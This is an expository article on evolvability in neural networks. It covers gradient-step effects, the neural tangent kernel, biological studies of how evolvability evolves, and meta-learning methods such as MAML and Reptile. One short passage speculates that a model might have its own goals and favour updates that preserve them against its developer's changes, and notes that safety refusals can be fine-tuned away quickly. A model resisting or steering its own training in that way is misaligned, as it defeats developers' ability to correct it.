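# Evolvability in neural networks: how training shapes the effect of later updates

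## What evolvability means for a neural network

Evolvability is a term from evolutionary biology for how likely a system's possible changes are to be useful. Two populations can be equally well adapted to their current environment but differ in evolvability. If the climate changes, mutations in one population may occasionally produce a variant that copes better, while nearly all mutations in the other are harmful or have no effect. A trained neural network has a comparable property. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine both how it behaves now and how the next round of training will change it.

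Biologists trace evolvability to the map from genotype to phenotype. The genotype is an organism's full hereditary information, and the phenotype is its observable form, development and behaviour. Mutation changes the genotype, selection acts on the phenotype, and the map between them determines which phenotypes are one mutation away. The map also matters when evolving computer programs, where the effect of a random edit depends on how the programmers chose to represent the program. Early attempts to evolve programs by random mutation and selection failed because, under a poor choice of representation, the edits were almost never improvements. A good map therefore can't be assumed, and a separate body of evidence addresses how natural selection could produce one.

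### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. It does this through long chains of simple arithmetic in which the weights are the constants. In the comparison with biology, the weights are the genotype, and the network's behaviour across all inputs is the phenotype.

The loss on an example measures the network's error, and it grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the direction opposite the gradient, which lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate, written η, sets how far they move. Practitioners usually compute each step from a few examples, because the full dataset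 is too large to go through every time. Any one step may well raise the loss on the whole dataset, but each step takes little computation, so training can include millions of them.

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining comes first, takes by far the longest, and uses broad data. Later fine-tuning is shorter and uses narrower data chosen for a specific purpose. Here, "update" means any change that training makes to the weights, from one gradient step to a whole fine-tuning run. A network's evolvability is how likely a typical update is to improve its performance on the data it is given next.

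Unlike a mutation, which occurs regardless of whether it helps, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss by construction on the example it was computed from. The open question is how the step affects everything else the network does.

### The effect of one step on other behaviour

Let z be the example that training uses for a step, and L_z the loss on it. Let B be any number that one can read off the network and that varies smoothly with the weights: the loss on some other example, say, or the log-probability that a chatbot refuses a certain request. After one gradient step on z, B changes by about

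ΔB ≈ −η ∇B · ∇L_z

Here ∇L_z is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇B is the gradient of B, which lists how sensitive B is to each weight. The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. When the weights move by a small amount, B changes by approximately the inner product of ∇B and that movement, which here is −η∇L_z. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), builds on this calculation and shows that the error is of order η² when the gradients stay bounded, so one can ignore it for small steps.

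Suppose B is the loss on a second example. If the inner product is positive, learning z lowers B too. If it is near zero, B barely changes, and if it is negative, B rises. Ren, Shangmin Guo and others sorted pairs of training examples in a similar way, as interchangeable, orthogonal or contradictory. Gradient agreement is the degree to which the gradients of two examples point the same way, and several training methods are designed to increase it.

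An experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, illustrates the formula. Ren trained a digit classifier for one deliberately large gradient step on a picture of a 4. The probability of the answer "4" rose for that picture and also for a picture of a 9, but barely changed for a 0. The gradients reflected something like the visual resemblance between a 4 and a 9, though no one had specified that resemblance in training. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same analysis to language models, examining how learning one response shifts the probability of others.

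Both gradients in the formula depend on the current weights, so a step on z changes B and also changes the gradients that will govern the next step. Training therefore alters how the network responds to later training, even if no one designed it to.

### Two models that behave alike and learn differently

The smallest example is a model with two weights, u and v, that predicts uv times its input, which is a straight line with slope uv. One version has (u, v) = (1, 1) and the other has (2, 0.5). Both have slope 1, so they give the same output for every input. Both are then trained toward slope 2 with the loss ½(uv − 2)². The gradient of this loss is (uv − 2)v with respect to u and (uv − 2)u with respect to v.

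| | Version (1, 1) | Version (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before training | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the loss | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −2) |
| Weights after one step, η = 0.1 | (1.1, 1.1) | (2.05, 0.7) |
| Slope after that step | 1.21 | 1.435 |
| Slope the formula predicts | 1.2 | 1.425 |
| Slope if η = 0.5 instead | 2.25 | 3.375 |

With η = 0.1, the unbalanced version moves more than twice as far as the balanced one, although the two gave the same answer to every input before training. With the slope as B, the formula predicts a change of η(u² + v²), which is 0.2 for the balanced version and 0.425 for the unbalanced one. The remaining 0.01 in each column is the η² error.

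Which version is easier to improve depends on the size of the update. With the larger step in the last row, the balanced version lands close to its target of 2, while the unbalanced one overshoots so far that its loss nearly doubles, from 0.5 to about 0.95.

Real networks contain many such trade-offs, since one can often scale up one layer and scale down the next without changing the output. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) uses this freedom in a training method that, at scheduled moments, jumps to weights with the same loss and the largest gradient it can find. Ordinary gradient descent then resumes, and the loss falls faster. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such methods, also covers work that moves to weights of smaller overall size, because gradients may pass through them more smoothly, and reports gains in both training speed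 and test accuracy. In the two-weight model these two goals conflict, because (1, 1) has the smallest weights and also the smallest gradient of any version with slope 1. Imbalance can also affect the kind of learning that occurs. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves a minimal model exactly and finds that starting weights which let the earlier layers learn faster can speed up the learning of new internal features. These exact solutions are for very simple networks, and no one has yet found them for deeper nonlinear ones.

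A looser kind of sameness, in which two networks agree only on familiar inputs, is probably more common in practice. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a small digit classifier with 4,810 weights and computed how a slight change to its initial weights would alter its trained weights. Training left changes along about 3,000 independent directions almost unaltered. Shifting the trained network along those directions had virtually no effect on its output for ordinary test digits, but it had about as much effect as any other shift on its output for white noise or digits with inverted colours. These shifts resemble neutral mutations in biology, which have no visible effect until the environment changes.

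### The neural tangent kernel

The empirical neural tangent kernel is a table of the inner products for every pair of examples, computed from the gradients of the network's outputs instead of its losses. The loss gradient is the output gradient scaled by the current error, so the kernel records how strongly two examples are coupled, and the errors determine the size and sign of the push. An example that the network already gets right has almost no error, so training on it changes almost nothing, however strong its couplings. A large entry indicates that a step which changes the prediction on one example will tend to change the other in a related direction (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). In the two-weight model, the entry for inputs x and x′ is xx′(u² + v²), and this value is the only difference between the two versions.

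*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved that, under a suitable scaling, it stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training as the network's layers grow infinitely wide. In that limit, training would have little effect on evolvability, because the couplings between examples are fixed before the first step. At finite width, the kernel changes during training. In the two-weight model, one step raises u² + v² from 2 to 2.42 in the balanced version and from 4.25 to about 4.69 in the other.

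How much the neural tangent kernel changes in practice depends on the stage of training. Ren tracked it through a long MNIST run and found that its overall size changed a great deal, while the ranking of which digits most affect which others stayed fairly stable. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that when training steps are large enough to be nearly unstable, the kernel becomes better aligned with the training target, so the network becomes more responsive in directions that help with the task. The paper's theory covers two-layer linear networks and, in part, two-layer nonlinear ones.

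The kernel seems more stable during fine-tuning. In the language models that *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) examines, it grows or shrinks but keeps nearly the same proportions, with a cosine similarity to the starting kernel above 0.99 (1 would mean exactly proportional). This suggests that the one-step formula, evaluated once at the start, is a decent guide to a whole fine-tuning run. The evidence is weaker for rare or unrelated behaviours, because the kernel's largest entries dominate the similarity score, and small entries could change a lot without lowering it much.

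### The likeness to Price's equation

Population genetics has a formula of nearly the same shape. George Price's equation, as Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out, gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + E(fitness × change from parent to offspring)

Fitness here is a parent's relative contribution to the next generation. The covariance is the part due to selection, because a trait spreads to the extent that its bearers leave more offspring. The second term, an average over parents, is the part due to transmission, where offspring differ systematically from their parents.

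To get from there to gradient descent, we can imagine a population of copies of one network, with a small independent random shift of variance η in each weight of each copy. If a copy's fitness rises one for one as its loss on z falls, the covariance between fitness and B across the population is, to first order, −η∇B · ∇L_z, which is also the formula for the change in B from a gradient step on z. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) develops the general case, in which selection moves the average traits by a covariance matrix times a list of slopes. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slopes become gradients, and familiar training algorithms are special cases. Adam, a widely used algorithm, takes a different step length for each weight and adds momentum from earlier steps, so the plain inner product needs a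 weighting.

The analogy between Price's equation and the gradient formula is limited in two ways. First, Price's equation is an identity that holds for any change that has taken place, whatever the cause, and Gardner stresses that it predicts nothing without a further model. The gradient formula does make predictions, and they are wrong for large steps. Second, a population responds to selection only along traits in which its members differ, whereas plain gradient descent can move every weight equally easily. Any unevenness in a network's response therefore comes from the map between weights and behaviour. This gives the kernel the role that heritable variation has in a population, and training can reshape the kernel.

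### Speed, benefit, and by whose measure

Discussions of evolvability in networks easily conflate properties for which the evidence differs. One is how fast a model changes, which is close to what older work on evolving neural networks often meant by the term. *Evolvability ES* (2019) searches for weights from which random mutations produce the widest range of behaviours. It also proves that, for any two continuous control policies, one can build a five-layer network that random mutations switch between the two. This shows how much a network's behaviour can change, but not whether any of the changes are good. *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) measures both how much fitness mutations destroy and how diverse the resulting behaviours are, and reports the two separately because improving one can worsen the other.

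A network can change quickly without improving on new cases. If the training example for the two-weight models was mislabelled and the correct slope was 1 all along, the step with η = 0.1 leaves the balanced model off by 0.21 and the responsive one off by 0.435, about twice as much. Even with correct labels, a network can fit its new examples quickly by memorising them, without improving on any others.

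Evolvability also depends on how we measure whether a change is useful. Biology mostly uses survival and reproduction, but for a neural network there are at least three candidates. The first is the training loss, which the gradient step actually lowers. The second is the developer's aim, which the loss is supposed to represent but sometimes doesn't. If someone fine-tunes a chatbot to stop refusing dangerous requests and the refusals vanish within a few steps, the model has adapted very well by the loss but badly by the aims of the company that built it. The third is the model's own goals, since a model may have outcomes that its behaviour reliably favours. By that measure, a useful update would leave those goals in place, even where the developer is trying to change them. Whether any current model has such goals, or could influence its own training to serve them, is much more speculative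 than how fast its weights respond.

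## How natural selection can make mutations more useful

Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce now. A mutation that will only help in a thousand generations has no advantage today, so it is puzzling how selection could produce a genotype–phenotype map under which mutations tend to be useful later. The usual answer is that if the environment keeps changing in similar ways, a map that suited past changes will also suit future ones.

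Suppose the climate alternates between cold periods, which favour large bodies with thick fur, and warm periods, which favour small bodies with thin fur. In one lineage, separate genes control size and fur, so each readjustment takes two mutations. In another, a single common mutation changes both traits together. Both lineages become poorly adapted when the climate changes, but the second recovers sooner. If poorly adapted animals leave 10% fewer offspring, and the second lineage recovers 30 generations earlier in every cycle of 300, its average advantage is 1% per generation. Each mutation spreads because it helps at the time, but in the long run the surviving genomes are those whose common mutations move traits along the directions in which the environment varies.

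### Two genes and a moving target

*Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model* (Draghi and Wagner, 2008) simulates this process in organisms with two traits and two genes. The phenotype is a point on a plane, with one coordinate for each trait. Each gene is an arrow, and laying the two arrows end to end gives the phenotype. Common mutations change an arrow's length, while rarer ones turn it to a random new direction. Changes in length can move the phenotype anywhere on the plane if the arrows are at right angles, but only along one line if both arrows lie nearly along that line.

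An organism at distance d from the optimal phenotype had fitness 1/(0.01 + d). The optimum jumped to a random point in a disc every 1,000 generations, and each run lasted a million generations. The angle between the arrows would average 45° without selection on it, but the median was about 59° when turning mutations were rare. In a variant where only one trait's optimum changed at a time, the median rose to about 67° with recombination (the mixing of two parents' genes) and 64° without it. The arrows also tended to line up with the two trait axes, which they had not done when the optimum jumped in random directions, so the map had come to reflect how the environment changed. When the optimum never moved, the angle did not evolve.

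Part of the explanation is that mutants with wide angles are better at taking over a population. Draghi and Wagner put one mutant among 99 residents that were equally fit in a new environment, then let only arrow lengths mutate. A 90° mutant displaced 0° residents in about 6.1% of trials, while a 0° mutant displaced 90° residents in only 0.9%.

Most of the effect seems to come from wide-angled populations being harder to displace. Turning an arrow usually changes the phenotype a lot, which can help a population far from the optimum but harms one close to it. A population with a good map gets close quickly by changing lengths, and selection then removes most turning mutations. A population with a bad map stays far away, where turning mutations can still help, so its map can keep changing. This process needs no foresight, because bad maps keep changing until a good one arises, which then tends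 to stay.

### Overfitting past environments

A map that suits past environments may fail in new ones. Machine learning has the same problem, called overfitting, when a model memorises its training examples and does worse on others. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) treats the evolution of development as a learning problem and tests whether the standard remedies for overfitting also work in evolution.

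Kouvaris and colleagues simulated an organism that develops through a network of genes, which switch one another on and off until they settle into an adult pattern. The patterns resemble insects with four features, such as wings or antennae, each of which can be present or absent. The class of interest contained eight combinations, but selection favoured only three of them, in turn. The researchers then started the evolved network from random states and recorded which adult patterns it produced. A network that had learned the general rule, that each feature varies independently, would produce all eight.

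The result depended on how often the target switched. When it switched every two generations, the network evolved a single compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At intermediate rates, such as every 40,000 generations, the network could produce all three past targets and a few new combinations, but it was strongly biased towards the past targets. No switching rate produced the whole class. Over time, the match to the whole class improved and then got worse, while the match to the three past targets kept improving, as in ordinary overfitting.

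Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Condition added | Counterpart in machine learning | Effect on generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the targets | Training on noisy data | Some improvement, but overfitting was only delayed |
| Cost on the square of each connection's strength | L2 regularisation | Some improvement, which lasted |
| Cost on the absolute strength of each connection | L1 regularisation | The network produced all eight combinations |

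A cost on the square of a connection's strength almost vanishes as the connection gets weaker, so weak connections survive. A cost on the absolute strength pushes all connections towards zero equally and removes those that contribute too little. Here, the connections worth removing linked features that occurred together only by chance in the three past targets. A sparse network therefore suited this problem, because the features were independent, but it might do less well where they are not. With the strength of the cost set to 0.22, the network generalised perfectly, but at 0.4 it learned nothing.

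The simulation contains only one genotype at a time and keeps a mutation only if it improves fitness in the current environment. A map can therefore become better at producing useful variation without competition between lineages, which makes the simulation more like training a single neural network.

### How general the effect is

More complex simulations support the basic idea but also show its limits. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each of two environments rewarded a different set of logical tasks and penalised tasks that the other rewarded. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and tested more than three million of its mutants with one or two mutations.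 When the environment switched about every 30 generations, a median of roughly 45,800 mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment, compared with 1 in a constant environment. When the environment changed just as often but at random, the median was 16, so change alone did not explain the increase.

These programs were no better than others at adapting to an environment with 127 entirely new tasks. A higher mutation rate did help there, and it evolved in both the regularly and the randomly changing environments when Kumawat and colleagues allowed the rate to vary. Evolvability can therefore increase in two separate ways. A better map can make mutations more useful for familiar changes, and a higher mutation rate can speed up change in general without improving the map.

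The effect also depends on which environments alternate. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025, *The variability of evolvability*) ran simulations with 105 pairs of environments, whereas most earlier studies had used a single pair. In some pairs, populations evolved so that a few mutations could switch them from one target to the other. In others, they evolved to develop differently in each environment without needing a mutation. Changing environments sometimes raised the best fitness a population reached. In other cases it lowered the best fitness, because adapting to one environment could leave a population on a plateau in the other, where most mutations didn't change fitness. Average fitness and robustness to mutation rose much more consistently.

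### The Baldwin effect

Organisms can also adapt by learning during their lives. This learning can influence evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, an effect named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Individuals that can quickly learn something useful leave more offspring, so genes that make it easy to learn become more common. In a second stage, genes may gradually come to specify the behaviour from birth if it stays useful and having to learn it is a disadvantage. The first stage is more relevant to evolvability in neural networks because it favours starting points from which learning is quick.

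*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) is the classic demonstration that learning can give partly correct genes a selective advantage. Its simulated organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the roughly one million arrangements is useful. Each gene either fixes a connection as present or absent, or leaves it open to learning, which tries random settings. Evolution without learning never solved the problem, because an organism with 19 correct connections was no fitter than one with none. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones needs about 1,000 tries on average, and each further correct gene halves that number, which makes the organism fitter. Selection pressure weakens once only a few connections are open, because learning them takes almost no time.

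Researchers disagree about what the simulation shows. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that it concerns the ability to learn and does not demonstrate that genes take over behaviour that was once learned. Its result also depends on the starting mix of genes. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, recount that learning gave a clear advantage under the original conditions, but that evolution without learning did equally well in a comparison version that started with no open genes.

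Fernando and colleagues applied the idea to modern neural networks. They evolved the initial weights of a network that had to fit a new sine wave in each "lifetime", using ten points and five gradient steps. The network's fitness was its error on other points of the same wave after those steps, and its offspring inherited the initial weights without the changes made by learning. No fixed network could do well, because the waves differed. Evolution found initial weights from which a network could quickly learn any wave in the family, with results comparable to those of a method that optimises the initial weights by gradient descent. This works only if the amount of learning is limited. In an earlier experiment that Fernando and colleagues describe, Keesing and Stork found that too much learning slowed evolution, because networks then did well from almost any starting point.

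The effect may extend to bodies as well as brains. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), simulated creatures evolved different body shapes, and each creature learned to control its own body during its lifetime. The average learning time halved within ten generations.

### Networks bred for quick learning

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) report an especially clear separation between what a network can do and how fast it can learn. Their networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. In each generation, they trained a population of networks for 100 passes through the data and selected those with the lowest loss. They then discarded the trained weights and created the next generation by adding random noise to the selected networks' initial weights.

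After 4,000 generations of breeding, the networks were no better at the task before training than the first generation had been, and their loss had sometimes risen. But they learned the task in 148 passes, while networks that had not been bred needed 1,597.

One reviewer for the journal eLife asked for a control that would show how much selection contributed, such as repeated rounds of brief training and added noise with no selection. The same reviewer found it implausible that evolution would pass on a complete set of weights, and suggested breeding the networks on a range of tasks before testing them on a specific one. The networks learned quickly on the same task they had been bred for, which is weak evidence that they would learn new tasks quickly. A second reviewer considered the method a rediscovery of existing ones, including that of Fernando and colleagues, and suspected that the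 results depended heavily on settings such as the amount of training per generation.

The missing control also matters because some of the speed-up could come from random drift in the weights. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, that noise alone would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly ten times their initial spread. Larger weights can produce larger gradients, as in the two-weight model. Breeding the networks with the same noise but choosing the parents at random would show how much of the speed-up came from drift.

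### Selection or by-product?

Many biologists doubt that selection for evolvability itself is a major force. The benefit comes later and is often small, while any harm to fitness can matter immediately. Recombination can also separate a gene that improves future mutations from the good mutations it helped to produce, so the gene does not spread with them. On this view, useful variation is mostly a by-product of traits that selection favours for other reasons. *Beyond Darwin* (2013), an interview on the subject, gives the example of physiology. Bodies already have mechanisms for adjusting to growth or changes in nutrition, and the same mechanisms can make a genetic change workable.

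*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) shows that direct selection is possible in real organisms, though under special conditions. For three years, the researchers required lineages of bacteria to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between making cellulose and not making it. They discarded lineages that failed to switch in time and replaced them with copies of successful ones. In one of the four populations, a lineage evolved a repeated stretch of DNA in a key gene that mutated about 10,000 times faster than before, which let it switch back and forth easily. Two other populations evolved higher mutation rates across the whole genome, and the fourth died out. The researchers imposed the competition between lineages, and sceptics think such competition is rarely strong enough in nature to build up complex adaptations.

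Recombination is a weaker objection when the gene that improves the genotype-phenotype map also affects the trait directly. In Draghi and Wagner's model, an arrow's direction determines both the current phenotype and the effect of later changes in length, so recombination cannot easily separate the two effects. Wide angles between arrows evolved with or without recombination.

Another reply is that evolvability often doesn't reduce present fitness. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, and a population can drift among them without losing fitness, even though they differ in which new phenotypes are one mutation away. Drift can also preserve slightly harmful changes, because chance outweighs very small fitness differences in a finite population. A spare copy of a gene, for example, may be slightly wasteful at first and later acquire a new function. Lehman and Stanley (2013) argue in *Evolvability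 Is Inevitable* that evolvability can rise even with no pressure to adapt. More evolvable lineages spread faster through the space of possible phenotypes and are more likely to found new niches, so they become over-represented in those niches.

Neutral drift allows evolvability to arise, but it does not ensure that the new variation is useful. Lehman and Stanley's mechanism favours lineages that change readily, whether or not the changes would help in a given environment. *Wanted* (2026), a paper on how organisms regulate biological noise, points out that noise likewise produces more harmful variants as well as more helpful ones, and that selection should increase variation only when the benefit outweighs the harm. The by-product view therefore seems to explain much of the origin of variation, but recurring environments remain the best explanation for why that variation would tend to be useful.

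### How gradient descent differs

Natural selection can only choose among existing variants, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change a network's weights. Gradient descent usually trains a single network, so there are no competing lineages, and no recombination to break up good combinations. Without recombination, one of the main objections to the evolution of evolvability no longer applies, but some of the mechanisms that might produce evolvability are also missing because they need competing lineages. An ordinary gradient step doesn't reward a network for learning well later unless someone adds that to the objective, as *Evolvability ES* does for random mutations.

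Noise also acts differently in gradient descent than in evolution. Mutations keep occurring even in a well-adapted population, and they can move it along neutral directions. The noise in gradient descent comes mainly from which examples are in each batch, so it is weak in directions that barely affect the loss on any example. In Belrose and Scherlis's digit classifier, differences along the directions that training barely changed look more like variation left over from initialisation than like the result of a population drifting along neutral directions.

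Two of the mechanisms seem more likely to carry over to neural networks. Kouvaris and colleagues needed only one genotype, a sequence of varied targets, and pressure towards simplicity, all of which have close counterparts in neural network training. The persistence of good maps in Draghi and Wagner's model may have a parallel in the size of gradients. If a network's internal features let it fit each new batch with small adjustments, its errors stay small and so do the gradients that would change those features, whereas poor features leave large errors and keep changing. This second parallel is a conjecture, and it could fail if the network can reduce its errors by memorising.

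If the theory applies to neural networks, the variety of the training data should matter as well as the amount. A network trained on many tasks with a common structure should learn a new task of that kind faster than a network trained on one task, even if the two start equally good at the new task. The advantage should shrink when the training tasks have little in common, or when the new task does not fit the pattern the others share. It should also depend on how training mixes the tasks, because long stretches on a single task could favour solutions that work only for that task.

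## Training a model so that its next update works well

Meta-learning is training that improves later learning. One way to do this is to include later learning in the objective, as Fernando and colleagues did when they evolved initial weights for learning sine waves. Gradient descent can find such weights more directly, because one can calculate how a small change to the initial weights would alter the loss after a step of learning.

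### MAML

The best-known method is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). It needs many related tasks, each with a few examples for learning and some others for testing. Each round of training has two steps:

1. In the inner step, the network learns a task. Starting from weights θ, it takes a gradient step on the task's learning examples, which gives adapted weights θ′ = θ − α∇L_learn(θ). Here α is the learning rate of the inner step.
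2. In the outer step, the algorithm computes the loss of θ′ on the task's test examples, adds up these losses over several tasks, and moves θ in the direction that most reduces the total.

The algorithm then discards the adapted weights and starts the next round from the new θ. The quantity it minimises is

Σ L_test(θ − α∇L_learn(θ))

with one term for each task. The loss of θ itself does not appear, so the initial weights can be poor at every task as long as one step from them leads somewhere good.

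The two-weight model, which predicts a line with slope uv, shows what this objective favours. Suppose two equally common tasks have target slopes of 0 and 2. Ordinary training on both tasks leads to a slope of 1, but its loss is the same at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). The MAML objective does distinguish them, but which one it favours depends on the size of the inner step.

| Average loss over the two tasks | Version (1, 1) | Version (2, 0.5) |
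|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one step, α = 0.1 | 0.320 | 0.165 |
| After one step, α = 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.664 |

MAML therefore prepares a network for a particular kind of update. Some researchers have tried reversing its objective for chosen tasks as a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

The outer step takes a lot of computation because changing θ changes both the starting point and the direction of the inner step, and tracking the change in direction requires second derivatives of the loss. First-order MAML takes less computation because it ignores these second derivatives. It computes the gradient at θ′ and applies it to θ.

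Finn and colleagues compared the two versions on MiniImageNet, a test in which a network must tell apart five new kinds of object after seeing one labelled picture of each. Guessing would score 20%. MAML scored 48.7%, the first-order version 48.1%, and a conventionally trained network that was then fine-tuned 28.9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring the loss after the update, and little from the second derivatives.

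### Sine waves that average to zero

The sine-wave task shows how far meta-learning can differ from ordinary training. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) defines each task as a wave a·sin(x + b), with a random height a and a random phase b that shifts the wave sideways. The network is given ten points on the wave and has to predict the rest.

At every x, the waves are as likely to be above zero as below it, so their average is zero everywhere. Joint training, meaning ordinary training on all the tasks at once, minimises the average squared error. That error is lowest when the model outputs zero for every input, so joint training produces a flat line that contains no information about sine waves.

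MAML also produces a network that outputs roughly zero before it trains on any points from the wave. But after 32 gradient steps on ten points, its output closely follows the wave, even far from those points. Many settings of the weights give a flat line, and meta-learning finds one from which the network learns quickly.

Finn and colleagues had earlier used a similar task, with phases covering only half a cycle. When they fine-tuned a jointly trained network on five points, it overfitted badly. The MAML network could infer the whole wave even when all the points lay in one half of the input range. It also kept improving over several gradient steps, although it had been trained to perform well after only one.

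### Reptile

Nichol and colleagues also introduced a simpler method, Reptile. It takes k ordinary gradient steps on one task, moves the initial weights part of the way towards the resulting weights, and then repeats this with another task. Reptile doesn't need second derivatives or separate test examples.

With one gradient step per task (k = 1), Reptile is the same as joint training, which learns nothing useful from the sine waves. With several steps per task, it works about as well as MAML. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there, shows what the extra steps contribute.

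Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on two minibatches (small sets of examples) from the same task. At the initial weights, these losses have gradients g₁ and g₂ and second-derivative matrices H₁ and H₂, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move.

The first step moves the weights by −αg₁. This changes the gradient of L₂ from g₂ to about g₂ − αH₂g₁, so the second step moves the weights by −α(g₂ − αH₂g₁). Together, the two steps give

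total movement ≈ −α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁

The first part is what joint training would do. To interpret the second part, note that the algorithm draws the minibatches at random, so either could have come first. On average, H₂g₁ therefore equals H₁g₂, and each equals half of their sum. By the product rule, that sum is the gradient of the inner product g₁ · g₂. Hence

average movement ≈ −α(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2)∇(g₁ · g₂)

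The last term moves the weights in the direction that most increases the inner product of the two minibatches' gradients. A step on one minibatch then lowers the loss on the other by more, according to the one-step formula. The network therefore becomes better at learning a whole task from a few examples.

MAML and its first-order version have the same extra term as Reptile. For the same learning rate α and number of steps, the term's weight relative to ordinary training is four times as large in MAML as in Reptile, and twice as large in first-order MAML. In all three, this relative weight grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, although the approximation fails if their product is large. Ordinary training on successive minibatches also produces this kind of term, without a meta-objective.

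The inner product of two gradients can grow because the gradients get longer, not only because they point in more similar directions. In the two-weight model, if both minibatches have the same error, the inner product is proportional to u² + v², so the extra term favours the unbalanced version.

Several experiments by Nichol and colleagues fit this analysis. Updates that used only the first gradient in each task worked poorly, and performance improved as the number of minibatches per task increased. Momentum, which carries part of each step into later steps, reduced performance, which makes sense if the benefit comes from successive steps using different examples. First-order MAML also got worse when its final minibatch repeated examples from earlier ones. However, Reptile had not worked in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, because joint training was hard to beat.

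### Fast learning or reused features

A network that scores well after a gradient step may have changed a lot or only a little. The step may have reworked its internal features to suit the new task, or those features may already have been suitable, so that only the final layer, which turns features into answers, had to change.

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) found that a MAML-trained network mostly reuses its existing features when it learns a new task. The final layer has to change, because its first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, so the researchers froze all the other layers while the network learned new MiniImageNet tasks. Freezing them lowered accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one picture per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. When the researchers let these layers change, the features before and after learning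 had a similarity score above 0.9, where 1 means identical.

They then removed the final layer and gave each new picture the label of the examples whose features it most resembled. The method used no gradient steps on the new task, yet it scored 48.0% with one example per class.

Meta-learning was still useful on this benchmark because it produced better features, even though the network barely needed to learn at test time. On the same test, features from MAML training scored 48.4%, compared with 39.7% for features from ordinary classification training and 32.9% for a randomly initialised network.

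Two replies argue that the finding does not apply to all methods and tasks. In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) reversed Raghu and colleagues' approach by freezing the final layer during the inner step, so the network could learn a task only by changing its features. With five pictures per class, this raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.5% on MiniImageNet and from 53.2% to 75.2% on a dataset of car models. It also helped when the training and test images were very different. Networks trained on cars and tested on MiniImageNet with one picture per class scored 33.7%, compared with 27.0% for MAML. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited their method better, but report that it also scored higher when each method had its best settings.

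Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, tested MAML on different tasks, each of which was to imitate a small random network. These networks differed mainly in their earlier layers, so no fixed set of features would suit them all. In one experiment, the features changed during learning by about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1 in Raghu and colleagues' work.

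A large change in features may not be useful. Miranda and colleagues found large changes even in networks that had overfitted, performing well on the 200 training tasks but worse on new ones. The overfitting disappeared in an experiment with unlimited training tasks, but that experiment also used sine waves instead of random networks, so the number of tasks may not have been the only cause.

Some evidence also suggests that changing features can be harmful. *Negative Inner-Loop Learning Rates Learn Universal Features* (Starshak, 2022) studied a variant of MAML that learns a separate step size for each weight. The learned step sizes were negative on average in every layer except the last, so the inner step tended to move the features away from what would help with the current task. Accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

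These results suggest that MAML changes features when the tasks require it, and that popular image benchmarks usually don't require it. Reusing features and changing them both make a network more evolvable, but reuse is more limited because existing features can help only with tasks they suit.

### Preparing for random mutations

*Evolvability ES* prepares a network for random mutations rather than for gradient steps, as MAML does. In each round, the algorithm makes thousands of copies of the network with small random changes to their weights and records how each copy behaves. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that add most to the diversity of behaviour. One version measures diversity by variance and the other by entropy, which is highest when the behaviours are spread evenly over the possible range.

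The method worked on a simulated running robot controlled by a network with about 74,000 weights. Roughly half of all mutations made the robot run left, and the rest made it run right. With the mutated networks, the robot travelled on average 92–94% as far as it did with networks trained only to run in one direction. With a four-legged robot, different mutations made it run in nearly every direction, at 83–85% of the usual distance.

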